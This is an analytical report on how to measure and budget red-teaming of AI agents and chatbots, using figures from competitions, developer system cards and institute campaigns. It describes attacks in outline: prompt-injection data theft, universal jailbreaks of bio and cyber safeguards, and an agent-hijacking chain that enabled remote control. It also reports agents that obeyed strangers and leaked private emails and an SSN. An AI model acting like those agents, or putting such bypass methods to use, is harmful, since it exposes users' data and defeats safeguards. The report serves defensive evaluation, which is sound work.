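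The most active people had about the same yield per trial as the others, since their share of trials matched their share of breaks. They seem to have found more breaks by making more trials. The published shares are approximate, though, so there could still be a moderate difference in skill. Experienced testers may also have chosen harder models, which would lower their yield.

The best testers in the 2025 results almost certainly needed fewer trials per break than the average of 29, probably because they reused attacks well. At the average rate, each of the five people who tied on 924 breaks would have needed about 26,800 trials, or nearly 900 a day for a month. Even at one minute per trial, that is almost 15 hours a day.

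Each of those five alone covered about 95 per cent of the combinations. An organiser who only wanted to know which combinations could fail might have hired one of them instead of running a public competition, but such a person is hard to identify beforehand. A competition also collects attacks from people who think differently, and this variety can matter more than the total number of attacks. In 2026, four of the five universal clusters came from one participant each. If any of those four people had not entered, the developers might not have learned of that person's template.

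The published rates are also less certain than they look. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 per cent for tool use. An interval that narrow is appropriate only if the trials are close to independent, but most came from about 50 people who repeated their own methods. A different 50 people could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

### Rules that change the yield

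Participants in 2026 probably needed fewer trials because they knew the conversation and the target action in advance. They also saw the agent's response immediately and could try again as often as they liked, whereas someone who sends a stranger's assistant an email containing malicious instructions may never learn whether the attack worked.

The target was also less protected than many products. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, and switched off thinking for most models. When they later reran the attacks on Kimi K2, 35 per cent worked without thinking and 30 per cent with it. The effect could differ for other models, because this test covered only one and the 2025 results for thinking were mixed.

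Other rules lowered the yield, since participants in 2026 had to conceal the attack from the user and could not adapt it over several turns. The prize rules in both competitions also affected how participants spent their time. Wyatt Walls, one of the five who tied in 2025, described the event as a race in which his prompts were good enough but not best practice. More careful attacks might have needed fewer trials but more hours.

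The ban on sharing attacks probably raised the number of breaks and lowered the number of findings per trial. Participants had to rediscover weaknesses others had already found, and each rediscovery counted as a break. A professional team would share its notes and avoid much of that repetition.

A handwritten attack may also include text that the tester did not write. Mint told Croft that a language model had drafted the 4,225-word text for one of his breaks. Typing it at 40 words a minute would take nearly two hours. Two campaigns with the same number of trials per break could therefore differ greatly in labour, so organisers who want to convert trials into hours should ask testers whether they used such help.

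## Yield in closed campaigns by developers, institutes and contractors

Developers, government institutes and contractors usually test agents in private and publish only part of what they recorded. OpenAI has described at least nine closed campaigns against its agents and the models behind them since July 2025, but it has given both hours and results for only two. Estimating the yield of the others requires assuming how long the testers worked.

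### The ChatGPT agent campaigns

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, uses a remote browser and a command line and can read accounts the user connects, such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, describes several campaigns by different teams.

In one campaign, 16 experienced testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to get biological weapons help that the safeguards should have blocked. They used an early version of the product's web interface, and all their conversations involved tools such as browsing. Each tester picked a scoring guide based on OpenAI's threat scenarios and tried to score as high as possible on it.

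The testers made 110 submissions they considered unsafe. They made another 69 that seemed safe but deserved a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

That is 8.9 per cent of submissions, but it isn't an attack success rate, because the number of trials is unknown. One submission could contain several conversations, and OpenAI does not say how many conversations the testers abandoned without submitting anything.

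Sixteen is also an upper limit on the number of findings. OpenAI fixed some of these cases and decided after review that others were allowed content, but did not say how many fell into each group. Several testers may have used the same weakness.

OpenAI did not publish the testers' hours. Because there were 16 testers and 16 results, the average hours per result equal the average hours per tester. One possible guide is the safety report for GPT-5, released three weeks later. CyberScoop quotes it as giving more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or about 22.5 hours each. If the biosafety experts worked that long on average, each result took an average of 22.5 hours and cost $2,250 at the invented campaign's rate of $100 an hour. If half of the 16 results were allowed content, the cost per finding would be $4,500.

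FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent's biological safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which bypassed some layers of defence but not all. If the 40 hours are tester-hours, each vulnerability took an average of about 13 hours to find, or $1,333 of labour. With only three findings, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 65 hours.

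FAR.AI did not get past every layer of the safeguards in 40 hours. This makes it unlikely that the same team would need less than about 13 hours on average to find a complete bypass, but the true average could easily be 20 hours or 200. The testing also raised the concern that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. A developer might learn more from that observation than from another partial vulnerability, but it does not increase the number of vulnerabilities found.

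The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks over four rounds, and OpenAI patched the system during the work. The early testing used a different model, o3, and older safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. UK AISI could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitoring models' reasoning, neither of which is public. OpenAI does not report how many hours this work took, and any total would include time spent testing o3.

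All these counts concern users who try to obtain dangerous biological information, a risk that agents share with chat models. OpenAI published no counts for prompt injection. Its staff and several cybersecurity organisations tested for it, focusing on attacks that could steal data. OpenAI withheld the details of attacks and fixes to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the attack texts, but the number of testers, hours or findings would probably not help an attacker much.

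The report shows that testers found useful scenarios. OpenAI turned some of them into a test of whether the agent ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages, and the agent passed 95 per cent of the time. In a similar test, where an attack tries to make the agent retrieve sensitive data and send it out, it resisted only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier OpenAI agent. Both tests covered the model without the product's other defences. The results suggest that data theft was a productive line of attack, but they don't show how long testers needed to discover it.

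Two small manual tests have complete counts. The agent avoided sharing sensitive data by mistake in all 8 tasks that OpenAI tried, and refused all 10 requests to make high-stakes decisions, such as on housing or credit, from highly sensitive personal data. With so few trials, these results are compatible with failure rates of up to about 31 per cent in the first test and 26 per cent in the second.

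### How a press account merged the campaigns

The day after the launch, VentureBeat described the red team as 16 PhD security researchers who had 40 hours to test the agent and discovered seven universal exploits. This combined figures from three groups. The 16 researchers belonged to OpenAI's network of testers, FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing, and UK AISI found the seven exploits. The article's opening therefore implies the wrong yield, although the article later credits UK AISI and FAR.AI separately.

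Dividing 40 hours by seven exploits gives 5.7 hours, or $571 of labour, per universal attack. Assuming that all 16 people worked 40 hours each gives 91 hours and $9,143, but neither figure describes a real campaign.

The correct figure could be higher than both of these false figures. UK AISI began this work in May, about ten weeks before the launch. If two people worked on it full time, which is only a guess, they spent 800 hours, or 114 hours per universal attack. That is 20 times the lower false figure.

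The article also reported 110 attacks ranging from prompt injection to biological information, but all 110 submissions came from the biological campaign. It later called the 16 results over the threshold "critical vulnerabilities" that OpenAI had resolved, although OpenAI had judged some of them to be allowed content.

Catalogues can omit campaigns entirely. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists only SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, under third-party testing and red-teaming. It is therefore safer to take campaign sizes from the developer's own report and to check which team produced each number.

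### What CAISI and UK AISI found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the clearest account of a closed campaign that hijacked a real agent. In July 2025, CAISI's specialists in cybersecurity and agent security studied ChatGPT agent, first through early access and then after its release. They found two new vulnerabilities in its software.

CAISI initially thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections. On further analysis, its team bypassed those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack. In some circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business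 day of receiving the report.

This work could count as two findings, one for each vulnerability, or as one finding, for the single working attack. If CAISI had stopped when the vulnerabilities looked harmless, it might have reported two minor flaws. The later analysis may not have added to the count, but it greatly raised the severity.

OpenAI's later bug bounty required an attack to work at least 50 per cent of the time. If an attack that works exactly half the time were rerun ten times, it would have about a 38 per cent chance of missing that threshold. An organiser who relied on one such check could easily discard an attack this serious.

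OpenAI does not report how many people CAISI assigned or how long they worked. If three specialists had each worked two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $24,000, more than three times the bounty's maximum reward of $7,500. CAISI also used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities, so tester-hours would not account for all of the work.

UK AISI's testing of biological safeguards continued until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. These probably include the seven universal attacks, so adding the two numbers would count some results twice. Other reports described errors in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. The testers used manual and automated methods, and OpenAI does not report the results of each separately.

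UK AISI had unusually good conditions for finding attacks. It had access to the monitors' reasoning, prototypes of the safeguards, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI could switch off individual defences for a test, and it disabled the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week. These arrangements should have reduced the hours per finding, but OpenAI's engineers also spent time preparing special configurations and attending meetings, and the cost of a similar campaign should include those hours.

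### Forty-seven reports and ten notable issues

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), two outside groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connectors, the links to services such as email, for prompt injection. They tested the whole product with its defences in place. After review, OpenAI identified 10 notable issues from the 47 findings the groups reported.

If the other 37 reports were all duplicates or mistakes, 21 per cent of all the reports were distinct findings, about half the share in the invented campaign. Checking each report for an hour and a half at $100 an hour would cost $7,050 in total, or $705 for each of the 10 issues. However, OpenAI also planned further work on other risks the groups had identified, so some of the 37 were probably real but less important. The number of distinct findings could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 47.

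The hours for this campaign are also missing. The total would be 80 hours, or 8 per notable issue, if each group had one person working half time, and 320 hours, or 32 per issue, if each had two people working full time. Even the higher figure seems plausible for a product-level test, but there is no way to choose between them from the campaign.

Published red-teaming totals for GPT-5 do not show how long the 10 connector issues took to find. CyberScoop quotes a total of more than 9,000 hours across all campaigns, whereas SC Media reports about 5,000, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. OpenAI's September account lists more than 5,000 hours for three campaigns on biological safeguards alone, so the spokesperson may have meant those. Dividing the 9,000 hours by the 10 issues would give 900 hours per issue, but most of the hours presumably went into testing other risks.

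Totals may also include work that was never meant to find failures. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the term red-teaming for an experiment that compared the scores of people without a biology background on one-hour exams taken with or without the agent. The published samples add up to 167 exams, or up to 167 hours of testing.

### The findings of "Agents of Chaos"

The academic study by Shapira and colleagues describes individual failures in far more detail than any of OpenAI's reports. Its twenty researchers counted at least ten significant breaches in two weeks, and it presents eleven case studies from that period.

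In one case, people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer files and reveal emails. The agents carried out most of these requests. One researcher accused an agent of breaching his privacy and told it that time was running out. The agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine that belonged to other people.

In another case, an agent refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information. A tester who tried only the direct request would have recorded a successful defence.

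Other case studies involved agents wasting resources in loops, an attacker posing as the owner, and agents spreading damaging claims about a person. These failures vary widely in severity, not all are security breaches, and some overlap. In both email cases, for example, an agent gave private messages to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry, so a strict reviewer might count them as one weakness and reduce the eleven cases to ten.

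Shapira and colleagues do not report hours, so only a rough range is possible. If each researcher worked 10 hours, the total is 200 hours, or 18 per case study. If each worked full time for two weeks, the total is 1,600 hours, or 145 per case study. At $100 an hour, labour would cost about $1,800 to $14,500 per case study. The $9,600 assumed earlier for setting up six agents would add roughly $870 per case study.

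The lower end seems more likely, because participation was voluntary and few academics can drop their other work for two weeks. A handful of people may also have done most of the testing, as happened in the 2026 competition.

The study also describes five cases in which attacks failed. For example, one agent refused to help send emails under a false identity, and others resisted an instruction broadcast to them. The researchers selected which cases to describe, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the eleven successes and five failures.

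### Campaigns in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. The six hours is one of the few precise labour figures for an attack that works in agentic settings.

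At $100 an hour, those six hours cost $600 in labour, much less than the $1,333 for each of FAR.AI's partial vulnerabilities. But this was the time for one attack, and another attempt by the same people could take far longer. If the time to find an attack varies randomly around a constant average, a single six-hour result is compatible with an average from under 2 hours to about 240. The six hours may also leave out time the experts spent learning the system or pursuing other ideas.

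Outside testers also looked for ways around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks the company had verified from these campaigns, but it doesn't say how many there were.

By September, the testers' results had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra's safeguards that met the criteria. The organisations combined human experts with automated methods and could see which safeguard layer had blocked an attack.

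To count, a jailbreak had to enable behaviour that OpenAI's policies were meant to block while leaving the model able to do the task well. FAR.AI's partial vulnerabilities from 2025 would probably not have met these criteria, so the fall from three results to zero does not measure the improvement in safety.

OpenAI does not report how many hours the four organisations spent or how many trials they ran. For its own automated testing, it gives a partial figure of about 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, which covers running the target model. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost $300,000, the price of 3,000 tester-hours at $100 each. A similar estimate of human effort would have made the four organisations' result much more informative.

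### Reported and missing figures

The hours per result are calculated. "Not reported" also covers cases where the developer published only a total for several campaigns.

| Campaign | Testers | Hours | Trials | Published result | Hours per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety experts, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 16 | Not reported | Not reported; 179 submissions | 16 submissions over risk thresholds, some later allowed | Unknown |
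| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not reported | 40 | Not reported | 3 partial vulnerabilities | 13 |
| UK AISI, biological safeguards, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 7 universal attacks; more than 12 reports by August | Unknown |
| Security organisations and OpenAI staff, prompt injection in ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
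| CAISI, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 2 vulnerabilities, combined in 1 working attack | Unknown |
| Two outside groups, ChatGPT connectors, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 47 reports, 10 notable issues | Unknown |
| Shapira and colleagues, six agents, 2026 | 20 | Not reported | Not reported | At least 10 breaches; 11 case studies | 18 to 145 per case study, with assumed hours |
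| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, 2026 | Not reported | 6 for the successful attack | Not reported | 1 universal jailbreak | 6 |
| Outside testers, GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Number not reported | Unknown |
| Four private organisations, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No qualifying jailbreak | Undefined |

None of these campaigns has a published number of trials, so their yields cannot be compared directly with the 29 or 31 trials per break in the public competitions. The two campaigns with known hours are also hard to compare with each other, because FAR.AI took 13 hours to find a partial vulnerability, while UK AISI took six hours to find an attack that worked on every request in the set.

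### What a count shows after the fixes

Developers normally fix what testers find before they publish the number of findings. If testers find seven attacks and the developer blocks all seven, the count applies only to the system as it was before the fixes. Finding the next attack could take ten minutes or a thousand hours. This is a serious objection to using past yields to measure present safety, and it applies to most of the campaigns in the table.

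A developer can show that attacks became harder to find as testing went on. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger during their collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is fairly good evidence because it comes from the attackers, but it would be stronger if it included the hours spent on each round.

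Suppose that four rounds of 40 hours each produced 3, 2, 1 and 1 attacks. The campaign would average 23 hours per attack, but the last two rounds took 40 hours per attack, so 40 hours is the better starting estimate for the next one. The testers may simply have run out of ideas, though, and a new team might find something quickly. Bringing in new testers for the last round would help to show whether the slowdown came from the team or from a stronger system.

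Developers can also retest old attacks. For Astra, OpenAI found no material regressions on the earlier jailbreaks it tried, and systematic variations of known attacks produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, so the fixes covered more than the exact wording of the original attacks. But OpenAI's automated search for new techniques still found additional jailbreaks, which it then had to address, so resistance to known attacks is a poor guide to the cost of finding a new one.

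The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning, and the organisations testing Astra could see where their attacks failed. An outsider with the same skill would probably need more hours per attack. However, outsiders can outnumber the testers and continue for months after the launch, so the extra time per attack does not guarantee fewer attacks.

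OpenAI also points out that it can ban attackers while they are still experimenting. During the ChatGPT agent campaign, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned the accounts of all the testers active then. Bans make repeated attempts harder for a user trying to misuse the agent. They are much less useful against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker may never use an account on the target product and can practise on a similar agent from another company.

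Fixes also need testing, and this does not always happen. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and UK AISI has no comparable figure for the final ones.

The most useful figure would be the number of hours testers spent on the final version of Astra without finding a qualifying jailbreak. If each of the four organisations had tested it for 40 hours, as FAR.AI did with ChatGPT agent, the total would be 160 hours, which would make an average of less than about 53 hours per jailbreak unlikely. With 400 hours each, that limit would rise to about 530 hours. OpenAI could publish the hours without revealing anything about the attacks.

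## Comparing the yield of agent testing and chat testing

Using chatbot test results to budget for a first agent campaign is risky because chat results vary enormously. In campaigns that report time, one success took from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, depending largely on the model and the harm. That range could easily hide a real difference between chatbots and agents.

### Chat campaigns that report time

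In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to make chatbots express stereotypes about graduates of regional universities in South Korea. The participants had attended such universities and knew the prejudice first-hand. Most attacked ChatGPT, and a few chose Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. Each had 45 minutes, though one stopped 10 minutes early. Together they made 82 attempts, and rated 52 as successes, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

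That works out to about 11 minutes per attempt and 17 minutes per success. At the invented campaign's rate of $100 an hour, each success would cost about $29 in labour. The researchers paid each person $38, or less than $15 per success, for an appointment of 120 to 150 minutes that also included training, questionnaires and an interview.

The successes were easy to get because one offensive reply was enough, and participants often got it by asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, such as a job interviewer. Participants also judged their own results, and a stricter judge might not count lines written for such a character as a serious failure.

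The participants were beginners, and most had conversations that stalled at first. They improved quickly after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, so a longer session might have lowered the average time. However, the 17-minute average doesn't include the work of looking after the participants, five of whom reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

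Getting dangerous biological information from a well-defended model takes much longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known universal jailbreak and apply it to the earlier model. The later model took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives more timings from the institute's red team, which Davies leads. The table combines them with the other chat figures.

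| Target and harm | Tester time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, stereotypes | 17 minutes (arithmetic) | Average per success |
| Earlier leading model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | One universal jailbreak, already public |
| Later leading model, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | One new universal jailbreak |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | One universal jailbreak |
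| The same model, other harms | About 10 minutes | One universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | One universal jailbreak, which also worked in agentic tasks |

Davies calls the time needed to attack a model a "pretty rough metric". For example, the first 10-minute figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering the public attack.

The institute's work is also partly automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an AI system that had refused a request. An hour of expert time may therefore include far more attempts than a person could type, and a team working entirely by hand will probably need longer.

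Davies reports that his team develops more sophisticated attack methods each time the defences improve, so the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, roughly 40-fold, may understate how much stronger the later model's safeguards were.

Newer models may take longer still. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer trajectories. An organiser testing a model like Astra should treat the six hours for GPT-5.5 as a minimum.

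### What has to match

An analyst comparing two yields should first check the model, its safeguards, the severity of the harm, the testers' skill, the attacker's knowledge, the rule for counting duplicates and the unit of measurement. Several of these can each change a result about tenfold or more.

A product's name may not identify the model being tested. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI tested both models with known jailbreaks and prompts about non-violent crime. The reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5 per cent of the time and the fast model 6.6 per cent. Two testers using the same website could have got very different yields without knowing why.

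Safeguards can affect yield even more. In automated testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete with one universal jailbreak. The attacker completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks with blocking off, 10.0 per cent with an early version of the safeguards, and none after further fixes. The yield of a chat campaign against the bare model is therefore a poor predictor of the yield of an agent campaign against the finished product.

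The definition of a break also has to specify which layer of the system must fail. OpenAI reports that experts testing GPT-5.5's biological safeguards got the model to fail, but that a separate monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This testing would count as much more productive if a break meant an unsafe answer from the model than if the answer also had to reach the user.

Severity explains some of the largest differences in timing. On one model, UK AISI needed about 30 times as long to break the biological safeguards as to get other harmful content. Davies attributes this to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. For the same reason, a campaign about insults in chat and one about stolen passwords in an agent would take different amounts of time, even on the same model.

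A tester's skill is easy to confuse with knowledge of the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But OpenAI again gave its expert testers inside access to the safeguards for GPT-5.6, and a beginner with the same access might do surprisingly well.

The rule for counting duplicates can change even a simple result. One participant in the stereotype study made eight attacks, five of which used role-play with different characters. Kim and colleagues sorted the attacks into six strategies. If each strategy counted as one finding, the testers would have spent about 2.5 hours per finding instead of 17 minutes.

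The unit of measurement can also mislead. Participants in that study succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, but an attempt averaged 6.7 exchanges with the chatbot, so they had only about 9.5 successes per 100 exchanges. The lower figure is the better comparison for a test that gives the attacker a single message, though neither may be suitable.

### The available pairs

Four pairs of results come closest to comparing chat with agents. In the table, "unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

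| Condition | Stereotype study and 2026 agent competition | 7-hour chat jailbreak and FAR.AI's test of ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.5 jailbreak in chat and in agentic tasks | Automated attacks on GPT-5.6 in chat and through tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Differs | Unclear | Same | Same |
| Safeguards | Differs | Unclear | Same | Unclear |
| Severity | Differs | Same kind of harm, but a complete attack against partial ones | Similar | Differs |
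| Tester skill | Differs | Both expert | Same | Same program |
| Attacker's knowledge | Differs | Unclear | Same | Unclear |
| Duplicate rule | Differs | Unclear | Only one attack | Same |
| Unit | Differs | Differs | One total for both | Same, but no human hours |

Participants in the stereotype study succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts, about 20 times the rate in the 2026 competition, which recorded 3.2 breaks per 100 trials. These rates cannot be used to estimate how easy chatbots are to break relative to agents, because the criteria for success differed. The competition's participants had to cause a specific action and usually hide it from the user, whereas the chat testers decided for themselves whether a reply was offensive.

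The 7-hour jailbreak of a chat model and FAR.AI's agent test, which averaged 13 hours per partial vulnerability, both concern biological misuse. FAR.AI spent longer for weaker results, which suggests that agents take more work, but the figures aren't directly comparable because 7 hours is the time to a first success and 13 hours is an average. The chat model is also unnamed, so the difference could come entirely from the models' safeguards.

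The GPT-5.5 jailbreak meets almost every condition because the same attack worked in both settings. The six hours cover a single piece of work, and nobody has published how much of it the agentic tasks required. The Star presents the six hours as the time it took to get hacking tips from a chatbot, so an analyst could mistakenly count them once as a chat result and again, from OpenAI's account, as an agent result, and conclude that the two took equally long.

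This case shows that work done for chat testing can also serve agent testing. When a user is trying to misuse the system, a jailbreak developed on short requests may also work on long tasks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checks whether an attack produces prohibited output on several examples, then tries the promising attacks on long hacking tasks. The quick first stage reduces the number of slow trials.

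An attack that works in chat may still fail in a long task, though. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak at each turn would make the attack far more expensive. For example, if each turn independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing the safeguards, and a single block ends the task, the attack would get through 50 turns only about 8 per cent of the time. An attack that reliably disables the safeguards would do much better.

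The automated attacks on GPT-5.6 give the best comparison per trial. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, for both the chat and the agent tests, and it could control only one message in each. TechRepublic reports failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05 per cent in chat and 3.77 per cent through tools, so the agent attacks worked roughly 75 times as often.

If a person achieved the same rates, spending 11 minutes on each chat trial and 45 on each agent trial, they would need about 367 hours per chat break and about 20 per agent break. Agent testing would then take far less time per break, even though each trial takes longer.

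Those rates may not apply to human testers. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, and the training may have helped more in chat than with tools. GPT-Red is also much better than people at some attacks. When OpenAI tested it on scenarios from the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13 per cent. Without a similar comparison for chat attacks, the 75-fold difference could be much larger or smaller for human testers.

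The tests also measured different failures: direct prompt injection in chat and indirect injection through tools. A model that only exchanges messages with its user has no direct equivalent of a poisoned email. The higher rate for indirect attacks in the 2025 competition can't be used to compare agents with chat either, because the direct attacks also targeted agents.

### Why the answer changes with the unit

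Agents give an attacker more places to put an attack than chat models do, which can raise the share of trials that succeed. But each agent trial usually takes longer, so agent testing can still produce fewer successful attacks per hour.

This comparison assumes that 5 per cent of chat trials and 10 per cent of agent trials succeed, and that each agent trial takes 45 minutes. The figure of 11 minutes per chat trial comes from the stereotype study.

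- Chat: 11 minutes / 0.05 = 220 minutes, or 3.7 hours per break
- Agent: 45 minutes / 0.10 = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours per break

The agent breaks twice as often per trial, but each break takes about twice as many hours. Agent testing yields more breaks per hour only if

p(agent) / p(chat) > t(agent) / t(chat)

where p and t are the break rate and the tester-hours per trial, as in the cost identity. An agent trial in the example takes about 4.1 times as long as a chat trial, so the agent's break rate would have to be above 20.5 per cent.

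In the next table, the chat figures stay fixed and the agent trial lasts 5, 32 or 147 minutes, the low, middle and high estimates given earlier.

| Tester time per agent trial | Hours per agent break at a 10% success rate | Success rate needed to match chat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| 32 minutes | 5.3 | 14.5% |
| 45 minutes | 7.5 | 20.5% |
| 147 minutes | 24.5 | 66.8% |

Agent testing would be more than four times as productive per hour as the assumed chat test if testers used prefilled transcripts and made small changes to an existing attack. With a slow graphical agent and a new attack each time, the chat test would be almost seven times as productive as agent testing. The organiser's choice of test method can therefore affect productivity more than whether the target is a chatbot or an agent.

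Waiting time also affects the comparison. If the agent runs unattended for 20 of the 45 minutes and the tester uses that time for other trials, each agent trial takes 25 minutes of labour. The labour per break then falls to 4.2 hours, close to the 3.7 hours for chat.

The dollar cost of a break also includes the test environment. If an agent campaign spends $6,000 on set-up, $2 per trial on model time and $100 an hour on testers, 200 trials would produce 20 breaks at about $1,070 each. A chat break would cost about $367 if set-up and model time were negligible. The agent break would therefore cost almost three times as much as the chat break, compared with twice as much if only testers' hours were counted.

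Removing duplicates can reverse the result again. Suppose 40 per cent of the agent breaks are distinct findings but only 10 per cent of the chat breaks are, because the chat testers keep reusing the same role-play. Excluding the cost of checking, an agent finding would then cost about $2,675 and a chat finding about $3,667. These percentages are invented, and the agent breaks could just as easily contain more duplicates, since one universal attack can break many agent scenarios.

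The time needed to check findings could favour either agent testing or chat testing. In the stereotype study, participants couldn't decide about 17 per cent of their own attempts. By contrast, TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got a vending machine agent in OpenAI's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, which is clearly the wrong price. But an agent break can take longer to explain and rerun.

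### When agent testing costs more

There is fairly good reason to expect agent findings to cost more than chat findings when the agent is well defended and the test is realistic. Participants in the 2026 competition needed about 200 trials per break for Claude Opus 4.5. At 45 minutes each, those trials would take 150 hours, about 20 times as long as the slowest chat jailbreak in the first table. That jailbreak was also universal, so it was probably more valuable than a single hijacked agent.

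However, a badly defended agent can take very little time to break. OpenAI tested several of its models with stored attacks hidden in search results and the output of other tools. The attacks succeeded about 58 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. At 45 minutes a trial, a success would take about 1.3 hours on GPT-5.1 and 8.3 hours on Sol. The assumed chat test falls between them, at 3.7 hours per break.

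The type of tool matters too. Another set of known attacks, delivered through connectors to services such as email, succeeded about 35 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and essentially never against Sol. These rates don't account for the work of finding new attacks, but an organiser whose agent uses an older or cheaper model could still find breaks within an afternoon by trying known attacks first.

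No fixed multiplier, such as "agent findings cost three times as much as chat findings", fits the published data, because results vary too much between models, harms and safeguards. An agent can fail much more often per trial than the same model does in chat, at least against one automated attacker. The data don't show which kind of testing gives human testers more findings per hour, because none of the four pairs includes separate hours and findings for comparable chat and agent tests.

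A fairly small experiment could settle the comparison for one product. The same testers would attack the same model in chat and as an agent, with the same safeguards and a harm possible in both settings, such as revealing a customer's address. Half would start with chat and half with the agent, so that practice wouldn't favour either. The testers would record every trial and all their hours, and somebody who hadn't done the testing would remove duplicate findings.

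At the rates in the worked example, 120 hours each of chat and agent testing would produce about 33 chat breaks and 16 agent breaks. If the breaks were independent, that would probably be enough to distinguish a twofold difference from chance. The labour would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. Comparing distinct findings would take longer because there would be fewer of them. The result would apply only to the model, safeguards and harm tested.

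## Drawing up a budget for a campaign

Published yields differ too much between products to serve as a price list, so an organiser has to estimate most of the budget from the agent at hand. The steps go in this order:

1. Fix what counts as a finding.
2. Run a timed pilot of 10 to 20 trials.
3. Estimate each term of the cost identity.
4. Set the number of trials.
5. Reserve hours for confirmation.
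6. Decide in advance when to stop.
7. Publish the denominators along with the result.

### Fix what counts as a finding

Changing the definition of success after testing can change the result a great deal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models in 945 contests, with up to 15 attempts in each. The attackers won 108 contests under the main success rule, which mostly checked particular fields in the target's output. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, gave 152 wins from the same transcripts.

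In one scenario with a compliance assistant, the count of successes rose from 0 to 24 out of 45. Some of the extra successes in the study only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the target broke its rule without necessarily revealing anything new. Either counting rule is defensible, but an organiser who sees both counts before choosing can pick the more convenient one.

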